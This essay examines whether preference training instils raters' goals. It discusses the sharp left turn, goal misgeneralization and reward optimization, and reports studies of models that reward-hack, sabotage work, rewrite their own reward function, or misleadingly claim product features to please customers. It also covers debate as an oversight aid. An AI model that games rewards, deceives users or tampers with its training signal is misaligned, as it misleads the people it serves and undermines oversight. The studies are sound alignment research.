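People often say that a generator trained on human choices has learned what people want. This combines three claims, which an example can separate. Suppose that, among replies to angry clients, raters preferred those that made a concrete offer, because in their experience an offer usually ends the quarrel.

The generator may have learned only the *behaviour* of drafting offers in answer to emails like those the raters saw. It may have learned a *goal* that still guides its output in cases unlike any the raters saw, so that it also drafts offers to landlords and insurers. Or it may have learned the raters' *purpose*, which was to end quarrels. It would then leave out the offer when a client plans to treat any concession as grounds for withholding the whole fee.

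All three produce the same drafts on the raters' own cases, so the preference data provide little evidence for distinguishing them. If making an offer and ending the quarrel went together in 99.9% of 100,000 comparisons, only 100 comparisons bear on which of the two the raters favoured, and hurried raters will have misjudged some of those. The best-of-n formulas don't help here, because a model's behaviour on a new kind of request depends on how the network generalizes.

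### The argument from evolution

Most of the debate about this question has centered on human evolution. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary. The base objective is the standard training uses to select a model, and the mesa-objective is whatever the model itself pursues, if it pursues anything. The paper uses natural selection and human beings to illustrate how the two can differ.

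The base objective in this story is inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies carried by relatives it helps. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, points out that our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of fitness because they lacked the concept. Humans later became able to reason about fitness, but they kept eating and having sex for the old reasons, and they invented condoms, which let them enjoy sex without reproducing.

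Soares expects something similar from AI. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and those lessons hold in new fields, so a capable system's abilities should spread far beyond its training. He sees nothing comparable that would pull its goals towards the ones its developers intended. He thinks a system will at some point become able to do much that nobody trained it to do, and its good behaviour in training will turn out to have been shallow. He calls this the sharp left turn. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky attributes the difference to feedback, because events correct a system's wrong beliefs but nothing corrects a goal that agreed with the training signal in every training case.

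Many people do want children, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas people compete hard for promotions and places at elite universities. Most tyrants did not use their power to father thousands of children. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and makes the child immune to disease. They expect most parents would welcome it, which suggests that parents care about children and families and not about their genes.

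The thought experiment is weaker evidence than men's low interest in donating sperm. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* notes that "gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, and that selection works on heredity. If it worked on molecules, animals could raise their fitness with almost no effort by storing spare copies of their DNA in every cell. Parents who want children that resemble them therefore want more or less what selection favoured, whatever the traits are stored in. But this reply doesn't explain men's low interest in donating sperm, which would also pass on their traits.

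### What did natural selection favour?

Several replies dispute the description of the base objective. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), a review of the debate, discusses one by Kaj Sotala, who argues that fitness measures the strength of selection and was never its target. Artificial breeding is the clearest example.

Suppose a breeder who prefers pale coats has 100 rabbits, and coat colour depends on one gene with a pale and a dark version. Each rabbit carries two copies of the gene, and 25 rabbits have two pale copies, 50 have one of each and 25 have two dark copies. She breeds all 25 pale rabbits, half of the mixed ones and none of the dark ones, so three quarters of the copies in the next generation are pale. If there are still 100 rabbits, the pale version has gone from 100 copies to 150, a fitness of 1.5, and the dark version has gone from 100 to 50, a fitness of 0.5. These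 values measure how strongly she favoured pale coats, but it would be odd to say that she was breeding for fitness.

*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) reaches the same view from the philosophy of biology. It compares four definitions of fitness and argues that each can serve as a measure of how intense selection is, which would explain why biologists can state the basic theory without the word "fitness". What selection favours also changes: dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the trees, and pale ones returned when the air cleared. On this account, humans never had a single goal to abandon. Selection favoured a mixture of drives, including hunger, sexual desire and care for offspring, and people still have them. In a 2022 survey, only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

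Byrnes accepts that the drives survived but thinks this leaves out how much behaviour has changed. He imagines a designer, Ev, who gave humans their drives 100,000 years ago, tested them in the Africa of the time and came back in 2025. The taste for sugar she gave them now leads them to ice cream and cola, and their curiosity about their surroundings leads them to explore video games indoors. Some take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Every drive still works as she built it, but the results would astonish her because people have changed the conditions she designed them for.

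Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, instead judges humans' alignment with evolution by how many of them there are. Humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than four orders of magnitude, so their genes have done extremely well, whatever humans think they are doing. He argues that if intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that died out this way, and we don't. Readers objected that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not their total number. If a gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than their neighbours, but each carrier slightly reduces everybody's offspring, the gene will spread through the whole population even as the population shrinks. Cannell replies that selection between groups works against such genes, but his critics think this force is far weaker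 than selection within groups.

Grace (2024) uses a still broader measure in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*. In her account, selection favours whatever comes into existence and persists, and humanity may well last a very long time and spread to other stars. One reader objected that survival is useful for almost any goal. People would try to survive whether or not they had acquired an aim from selection, so their survival is poor evidence that they did.

 

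People would try to survive whether or not they had taken on a goal from natural selection, so their survival is poor evidence that they did.

Byrnes thinks the question of what selection was "really" for has no answer, because many different aims would have led Ev to design the same ancient humans. If people one day replace their DNA with something better, she might be pleased or horrified, depending on which of these aims a storyteller gives her.

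Preference data have the same gap, except that the raters had reasons for their choices, and developers can ask what they were. The pairs of chosen and rejected replies don't include those reasons, and training normally uses only the pairs.

### How training differs from evolution

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that humans changed abruptly but argues that the cause has no counterpart in AI training. Genes set up a brain, the brain learns for a lifetime, and death then erases what it learned. At two updates a second over a 20-year generation, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. Once culture let people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they had learned, knowledge accumulated roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

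Pope argues that to reproduce this, developers would have to build a learner whose own training signal contained nothing about human values, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without supervision, which no sensible developer would do. Ordinary training instead directly adjusts the network that produces the answers.

The critic in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that evolution selects genomes, and a genome has to specify a brain that will grow up in an unknown environment. It may be close to impossible to write an abstract aim such as "maximize your genetic fitness" into DNA so that every adult holds it. Evolution's failure to do this is therefore little evidence about training, which sets the weights of the finished network directly. The nearest equivalent in AI would be trying to instil a goal by choosing only the network's architecture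 and a few settings.

Both arguments are good reasons to put little weight on the evolutionary case, but neither is evidence that trained models take on the goals of those who selected them. The critic still accepts the weaker claim that selecting things by some criterion can produce things with goals other than meeting that criterion, as happened with humans. We need experiments on trained networks to learn how often this happens with them.

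### What breeders get for their choices

Selective breeding is closer to preference training in one respect, because a person with a purpose chooses and sees the results. It still acts through genomes, so Pope's objection applies to it too. But it has a long record that includes measurements.

Breeders reliably get the trait they select. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from two meat lines, unselected since 1957 and 1978, alongside a commercial line from 2005, all on the same feed. At 56 days the birds weighed 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams, respectively. Other traits changed along with growth. Knowles and colleagues (2008) assessed about 51,000 commercial chickens in Britain at an average age of 40 days and found that 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk. Feeding and housing also contribute to lameness, so selection doesn't account for all of it.

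The covariance rule that describes preference training, known to biologists as part of the Price equation, also describes these side effects. Any trait that tends to accompany the chosen one changes with it, whether or not the breeder has noticed.

American breeders developed the Lenape potato for making crisps and released it in 1967. It fried very well, but nobody noticed before its release that it also contained unusually high levels of the natural toxins that protect potatoes from pests. It was off the market by 1970. The breeders had selected potatoes by how well they fried, which did not reveal the toxins.

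The setting in which selection happens can affect which other traits are selected along with the intended one. Laying hens share cages, and a hen may do well partly at her cage-mates' expense. Muir (1996) kept hens in family groups and selected whole groups by how well they did. Between the second and fourth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, and yearly eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237.

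These cases concern bodies and output, but behaviour matters more for the question of goals. The best-known evidence on behaviour is a Soviet experiment on silver foxes. From 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and his successors chose which foxes to breed only by how they reacted to people. Trut (1999) reports that the friendliest class, pups that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, made up 18% of the tenth generation and 35% of the twentieth. The foxes also developed floppy ears and patchy coats. Lord and colleagues (2020) showed that the founding animals came from fur farms where people had already bred foxes, and that some of these traits predated the experiment, so the evidence that selection caused them is weaker than the evidence that it caused the friendliness.

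Friendliness towards people shows up with new people in new places, so it is more than a reaction to one test. Herding dogs show how such a disposition can carry over to new situations without the breeder's purpose. A border collie with no sheep may try to herd children or chase cars. Shepherds wanted their flocks moved, and their choices produced a dog that likes to chase and circle moving things. On a farm, this inclination serves the shepherd's purpose because the shepherd is there to direct the dog.

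### What reward does to a network

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against the common view that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. Reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a network, strengthening whatever computations came before a high score. Nothing in that process makes the network value the number. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward, and he does not expect ordinary training to produce one. He limits the claim to methods that adjust a model directly and do not explicitly plan for reward. Even with these methods, a network could in principle learn to plan for reward internally.

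His argument implies that a generator trained with a reward model need not be scheming for approval. It also implies that the generator need not share the purpose of the raters whose judgments trained the reward model, because the reward contains no description of that purpose for the generator to read.

Turner's later essay on the same question separates reward optimization from specification gaming, where a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results into its code. Models often do this. Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions are examples, and neither required the model to be pursuing the score. On reward optimization, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude in stages to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner reads this as support for his view, while Anthropic's researchers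 stressed that it had happened at all.

Turner has since moved somewhat towards his critics. The text used to pretrain language models includes descriptions of AI systems that chase reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen a line of thought that is already there. He still predicts that standard training will not produce a system that pursues the reward signal itself more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. He also warns that a model's written reasoning cannot settle whether reward is its goal, because "To get a higher reward, I should do this" may express a goal or be a loose way of saying "to do well".

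### What trained models carry into new cases

In a classic experiment on goals in new cases, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin at the far end (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. Its behaviour on the training levels showed that it could play well, but not which goal it had learned.

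That agent was small and knew nothing except its game. Language models start from an enormous amount of human writing, which might help them infer what people meant. Beren Millidge, as summarized by Byrnes, argues that knowing what people want is generally easier than knowing how to achieve it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague still has a firm opinion about whether to make one, and a model can learn such opinions from people. On this view, goals should generalize further than abilities.

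Two results from 2025 show that language models generalize well beyond the behaviour in their training, in a direction that depends on context. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave malicious or anti-human answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. This wider misbehaviour did not appear when the training requests asked for the same insecure code for a security class.

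MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning at Anthropic. They gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat, and also began to sabotage other work and cooperate with malicious users. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but did not develop the other misconduct.

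So training on a behaviour can change a model's broader character, and the effect depends partly on the apparent reason for the behaviour. Neither experiment used ordinary preference data, and both sets of researchers chose conditions to bring out the effect. Still, the results suggest that a language model may respond to something like the purpose behind its examples, which partly supports the optimists. The same warm replies might lead a model to generalize towards kindness if raters chose them because warmth comforts people, or towards telling people what they want to hear if raters chose them because flattery is pleasant.

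Preference training can also make a tendency too rigid. The one-sided models of Dierking and colleagues often kept to their side even when asked for the other. This tendency passes the test of holding in new cases, but it works against the person making the request.

### What a generator that only proposes has to have learned

The narrow version of the amortization argument requires only that behaviour transfers to the generator. A filter that ranks drafts with a reward model has no goals, so a generator can learn to produce the drafts the filter would rank highly without having goals either.

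But no rater ever compared replies to the designer's email, so the argument requires the trained behaviour to extend to requests that only resemble the ones raters saw. That is a modest assumption for everyday emails, and evidence that trained generators win more approval from new people on new requests supports it. For unusual requests, the argument requires the model to have learned the raters' goal, and the experiments show that a model can carry a stable tendency into new cases even when it isn't the intended one. When the usual kind of reply would do harm, as with the client who exploits concessions, the drafts help the designer only if the generator has learned the raters' purpose or she supplies her own.

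Byrnes's review explains why this matters less for a generator that only proposes than for the systems Soares worries about. Byrnes divides progress into generating ideas, selecting the ones that work, and building further on those. He thinks much of the disagreement comes from picturing different systems. Pessimists imagine an AI that does all three alone, and so keeps changing its own circumstances, as humans did. Optimists imagine people involved at almost every step, who can revise what they want as new options appear. In January 2025, Byrnes thought public models did little more than generate ideas, and people had to do the selecting and building.

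A person who picks every draft is like a shepherd working with a collie. The dog's inherited tendency to herd is useful because the shepherd knows where the sheep should go. This works less well as the generator does more between human choices. An agent such as Composer may take many steps before anyone reviews the result, so a tendency that goes wrong early affects every later step. Byrnes expects people to build systems that run the whole loop themselves, and he doubts that today's reassuring arrangement will last.

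Even with a single email, the model's tendency shapes the drafts before the designer chooses among them. If all four make an offer, she has to think to question whether she should concede at all, and then request a draft without an offer.

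## Does it help to train on later outcomes or informed judgments instead?

Raters usually judge a draft before anyone can know what it will lead to. Researchers have also tried rating drafts by their real or simulated consequences, and giving raters more time, help and information.

### Why an immediate rating is partly a forecast

When the designer rates a reply before sending it, she is predicting how her client will take it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that most ratings of advice work this way. The value of advice depends on what the person does with it and how that turns out, so an immediate rating depends on a forecast. The assistant can influence that forecast, so it can earn a higher rating by making the person more optimistic without giving her better advice.

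In an invented example, a shopper needs an 8K television, and the listing for the only set she can afford does not give its resolution. A suitable set is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving the shop 0. If this set has a 20% chance of being 8K, buying it is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. An honest chatbot tells her the resolution isn't listed, and she leaves with 0. If a second chatbot claims without evidence that the set is 8K, and she becomes 90% sure of it, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it. She rates the second chatbot higher, although its claim leaves her 0.6 worse off on average.

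Liang and colleagues call their remedy reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the person acts on the advice, a second model, the world model, generates a likely outcome, which the rater sees before giving a rating. In the example, the set turns out to be unsuitable in most simulated purchases, so the false claim now averages −0.6. The world model is not given the sales talk, so persuasive wording cannot improve the result it predicts.

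An inaccurate world model can give the assistant a reason to distort the truth. Liang and colleagues conclude otherwise, because the model's errors don't depend on what the assistant says. That is true of the predicted result of each purchase, but the assistant's words still determine whether the shopper buys. If the world model wrongly puts the chance of 8K at 70%, a simulated purchase is worth 0.4 on average, while the honest answer that sends her away is still worth 0, so training would again reward the false claim. Hindsight simulation trains an assistant to steer people towards choices with good simulated results, which often requires honesty but does not guarantee it.

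### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise people about products, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation involved three options. The listing for each option gave a price and described eight features as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot saw the full listings, while the customer saw at most the prices and had to ask about the rest.

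The training used simulated customers, all played by Llama 3.1 70B. Each customer consulted the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy and said which store had served them better. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training in each of the three settings. In the hindsight version, the customer compared the stores only after learning whether the purchase met their stated need.

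They scored the result with a measure of true utility that the chatbots never saw:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the item lacks the feature the customer needs
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid

In one test, the customer needed an 8K television. Sets A and C both had 8K, and A cost $1,860 while C cost $1,438. Set B cost $1,010 and had no resolution listed. Buying C scores 1, buying A scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77, and buying B scores −1 if it lacks 8K. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B was 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

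The table gives the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters in the shopping setting. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Signal | Customer rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Outcome simulated by the chatbot's own small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
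| DPO | Immediate rating | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. No purchase scores below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed. Yet almost all of them were fully satisfied when they gave the rating. The same happened with restaurants and courses.

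Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 with 200 people, who each shopped in one of ten scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Finally, those who had bought something chose whether to keep it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
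| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two chatbots apart until they saw the outcome, so a company comparing them by immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the better one. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update relied on similarly early reactions.

### What happened to truthfulness

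*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, studied how ordinary preference training affects honesty. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The paper measured how often a Llama 3 chatbot claimed that the cheapest product had the feature a customer needed, before and after training on immediate satisfaction.

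| What the listing showed | Chatbot claimed the feature, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They also asked the model separately whether it believed the product had the feature, and compared its answer with what it told customers. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the two, so 0 means claims follow beliefs closely and 1 means they are unrelated. The index rose by about 0.29 after training. Liang and colleagues infer that the model had stopped reporting the facts reliably, rather than become confused about them.

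The trained chatbot also misled people without stating anything false. When a customer who needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter asked which options had one, the chatbot recommended the cheapest model, whose listing did not specify its filter, even though another model had a HEPA filter. It said the cheapest model "may meet" the requirement and praised it as popular and bagless, but never mentioned the filter. Such half-truths were associated with a larger drop in utility after training (0.89) than before (0.49).

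All the preference-trained models in *Machine Bullshit* learned from immediate ratings, so the evidence on hindsight training comes from general benchmarks in the *RLHS* paper. Liang and colleagues trained Llama 3 models only on shopping conversations, then tested them on these benchmarks. On a set of tests for invented facts, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after hindsight training. On a test of how much answers shift to match the user's preferences, the scores in the same order were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 (lower is better). The gain in accuracy is encouraging because the tests had nothing to do with shopping, but the change in sycophancy is small.

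### What simulated hindsight leaves out

The evidence is narrow because the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and the people in the human study spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase. To check that the simulated customers resembled real ones, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios. The simulated choice of store matched the majority's in all ten, but a simulator that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about 6% of the time.

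The outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. The designer would need a model of how one particular client reacts to an apology and whether he comes back next year. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. They prove that simulating further ahead brings the rating closer to the full value of the advice, but the improvement can be slow. If each month's benefits count 90% as much as the previous month's, a year of hindsight still leaves 28% of the largest possible error. The proof also assumes that the simulated year resembles the real one.

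An outcome can also look good when a better option was available. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it, and the outcome looked like a success because the racks adjusted. The purchase scored 0.81 instead of 1 under the utility rule, but the rater never saw the cheaper machine. Liang and colleagues describe this as a weakness of hindsight that covers only the chosen item. Real outcomes have the same limitation, because nobody observes what the rejected options would have led to.

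### Waiting for real outcomes

Some developers can wait for real outcomes instead of simulating them. *Future-as-Label* trains forecasting models on how real events later turned out. It hides from the model everything published after the forecast date, then scores the forecast against the result. The result provides evidence the forecaster didn't have, while a model that judges forecasts from the same information may repeat the forecaster's mistakes.

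*Future-as-Label* (2026) studies forecasting, which is a favourable case because forecasts rarely change the events they predict and most events have a clear result. Code is a harder case. Cursor already rewards its agent for edits that stay in the codebase, and a natural extension would be to check whether the code is still there months later. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) provides data on what such a signal would contain. The study tracked about 649,000 lines of code that people and AI agents had added to 215 open-source projects, following each line until someone changed it or 2025 ended.

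A reward based on whether lines of code survive would always apply to a model that users no longer had. Among lines that somebody changed, the median time to the first change was 40 days. Cursor updates its agent about every five hours, which would mean around 190 versions in that time.

A change to code doesn't always mean the code was bad. About 36% of changes to code written by AI agents fixed bugs, while 38% improved the code or added features. The proportions were similar for code written by humans. Penalizing every change would therefore penalize code that people improved or extended about as often as code that had bugs.

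A file's size and recent history were better predictors than the code itself of whether somebody would later change the agent's code. Given one file that somebody later changed and one that nobody did, predictions based on the file's history picked the changed one 78% of the time, compared with 70% for predictions based on the code's text. A reward for code that survives would therefore partly reward an agent for working in files that people rarely change. It is also not always clear who wrote the code. When the researchers inspected 325 contributions credited to agents, they found that the agent had made all the substantive changes in 67%, and people had written some or all of the code in 28%.

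Even the comparison between agents' code and human code depends on how one counts. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project with 100 human contributions. Somebody reformats one contribution of 10,000 lines within a week, and nobody touches the other 99, which have ten lines each. People have then changed 91% of the lines but 1% of the contributions. In the real data, agents' code lasted longer than human code when every contribution counted equally, but the difference was not statistically significant when every line counted equally.

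Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed their data in 88 defensible ways. Code from assistants that developers supervise closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code under most analysis choices. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people changed code from Devin, an agent that works more independently, sooner than human code. When the researchers accounted for one commit often changing many lines in a project, only 3 did, no more than when they shuffled the labels. A company training a model on code survival would have to make the same choices in its reward, and a careless choice could teach the model to respond to noise.

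### Separating a good decision from good luck

Whether a client pays depends partly on things other than the quality of the reply, such as whether he was about to go bankrupt or had already decided to pay. Averaging over many cases removes this luck, but it takes a lot of data. Suppose that 66% of clients pay in full after one kind of reply and 70% after another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a developer would need about 2,100 outcomes for each kind. Most freelancers' clients never report back.

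*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a way to get clearer evidence when the task runs on a computer. The researchers look for forks, where several attempts at a long task share the same history and then take different directions. Chance decides which direction each attempt takes, so a difference in the final results mostly reflects the decision at the fork. Later work also affects the results, so they keep only forks where the outcome clearly follows from the decision. They can then label the better direction without asking an expert.

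This approach requires running every branch to its end. A software agent can do that because a computer can restore the same starting state for each attempt, but the designer can send a real client only one reply.

### Later satisfaction, and the people who don't answer

When a product has no clear result, the obvious delayed signal is what people say when asked later. Early and late answers can differ sharply for chatbots that people use for company. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment in which talking to a chatbot raised people's momentary well-being more than writing in a journal did, especially when the topic was negative. The experiment did not settle whether the gain lasts.

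*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This doesn't contradict the first study, because the products and users were different and the second study did not assign people at random. But a company that trained on the first study's kind of measurement would not learn how its users were doing a year later.

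Only 439 of the 1,182 users (37%) answered the second survey. If 60% of those who answered were content, the share of all users who were content could be anywhere from 22% to 85%, depending on the people who didn't answer. The researchers corrected statistically for who had dropped out, which requires assumptions about why people leave. Of those who answered, 108 had stopped using chatbots, so a company that surveyed only its current users would have missed about a quarter of these respondents.

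The product can also influence how people later judge it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering advice made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a relationship. Someone who ends a friendship on such advice may report a year later that the advice was sound. By then she knows more about her life without the friend, but no more about how the friendship would have gone, and she still judges the advice with the confidence the chatbot gave her.

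### Early measures that stand in for late ones

Statisticians often replace a slow outcome with a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) shows that employment over the first year and a half of a Californian job training programme would have been enough to estimate its effect on employment over nine years. The method works if the programme affects the late outcome only through the early measures, and if those measures predict the late outcome in the same way with and without the programme.

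Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors once prescribed drugs to suppress them. In a trial that Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The trial had enrolled only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs suppressed, so the surrogate measure had improved in all of them.

Training against a surrogate makes this kind of failure more likely, just as training against a learned reward does. Suppose that 40% of clients answer a freelancer's emails warmly, and that 90% of those clients pay in full, compared with 50% of the others. Overall, 66% pay in full. A developer then trains an assistant to get warm answers, and their share rises to 70%. If the earlier payment rates still held, 78% of clients would pay in full. But if the additional warm answers all came from clients who had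 just received a discount, none of those clients will pay the full fee, and the share of all clients who pay in full falls to 51%.

A surrogate is safer if it is based on conditions the generator cannot easily imitate. Developers can also keep measuring the real outcome on a small sample and refit the surrogate when the two diverge.

### Helping raters judge

Training on informed judgments avoids waiting for outcomes. Raters still judge before the consequences occur, but they get help that should bring their judgment closer to the one they would reach with full information.

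Written critiques can help raters. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an OpenAI model to point out faults in code. For real errors in ChatGPT's code, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases. The model also found more bugs than the contractors, but it invented some, which could lead a rater to reject good code. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

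In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims, whereas a single adviser arguing for one answer has no opponent to do this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues had used. The judges could not read the passage, only the debaters' arguments and quotations, with genuine quotations marked. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

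The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, partly through best-of-n selection, and the judges became more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a generator trained to win approval made judges less accurate. The presence of an opponent in debate is a plausible reason for the different result, though the experiments differ in several ways. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used reinforcement learning to train debaters to win and found that judges' accuracy rose by about 4 points, while training single advisers to persuade brought no such gain.

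Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. On every task, debate worked better than a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone in reading tasks where only the debaters had the text, but the results of that comparison were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information.

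Help can also replace a rater's judgment instead of improving it. In their work on bullshit, Liang and colleagues compared the AI judge that labelled their data with human raters in two ways. When ten people assessed each answer on their own, they agreed with one another only slightly more than by chance, and the majority agreed with the AI judge in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of bullshit. When other participants first read the AI judge's verdict and reasoning, the majority agreed with it in every case. The reasoning may have shown people what they had overlooked, or it may have persuaded them without improving their judgment. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people probably anchored on the verdict.

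These experiments measure how well people judge. They don't show whether a commercial generator trained on assisted ratings serves its users better, since training will also push the generator toward faults that the assistance tends to miss.

### Experts and written rules

Experts working without a time limit come closest to the oracle reward, but they are too scarce to rate millions of outputs. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model with a small number of expert judgments. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for research on AI alignment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, acted as the expert and wrote detailed reports on some of the plans, and a cheaper grader used those reports to score the rest. Unlike a single score, a written report can explain what was wrong with a plan. Because the expert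 was a model, the paper shows how to apply an expert's judgment to more plans, but not that the judgment is right.

Human experts may also lose their advantage over models. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians help write criteria for judging answers to medical questions. By these criteria, physicians could improve on answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models when shown them, but could no longer improve on answers from its April 2025 models. The physicians were still useful for deciding what a good answer should contain.

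Developers can write such standards down in advance and have a model apply them. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke OpenAI's policy on refusals into simple statements about a reply, such as that it lectures the user. A model checked each statement, and the results became part of the reward. The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

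Written rules work well when the developer can state what it wants and a model can check it from the text. A model can check "Do not lecture the user" this way, but not "Do not concede a point that this client will use against her," because the text doesn't show what the client will do. Rules also reflect the values of whoever wrote them, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with rules about empathy showed.

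### Asking people what they want to see

Ranking systems have their own version of informed judgment. Instead of inferring preferences from clicks, a platform can ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict the answers, and add the prediction to the ranking score:

score = predicted engagement + w × P(user calls the post worthwhile)

In the earlier example of reply-heavy ranking, a post that people liked scored 0.235 and a post that provoked replies scored 0.56. Suppose 60% of users would call the first post worthwhile and 20% the second. The first post then ranks higher only if w, the weight on this stated preference, is above about 0.8, and the company still chooses that weight.

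Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence, including experiments by platforms, in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back, but adding survey answers and measures of quality can increase retention further. Companies therefore don't always have to sacrifice long-term use to respect stated preferences. But these changes seldom affect satisfaction, well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect.

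Stated preferences have their own errors. People may describe what they think they should want, and few users answer surveys. The Twitter audit showed that reflection doesn't remove partisanship either.

### What would she want if she knew?

Both remedies assume that a better-informed person is a better judge of her own interests. The philosopher Peter Railton based his account of a person's good on this idea. *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, but doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who fully understood himself and his situation, and reasoned without error, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. On Railton's account, this is what makes clear fluids good for him.

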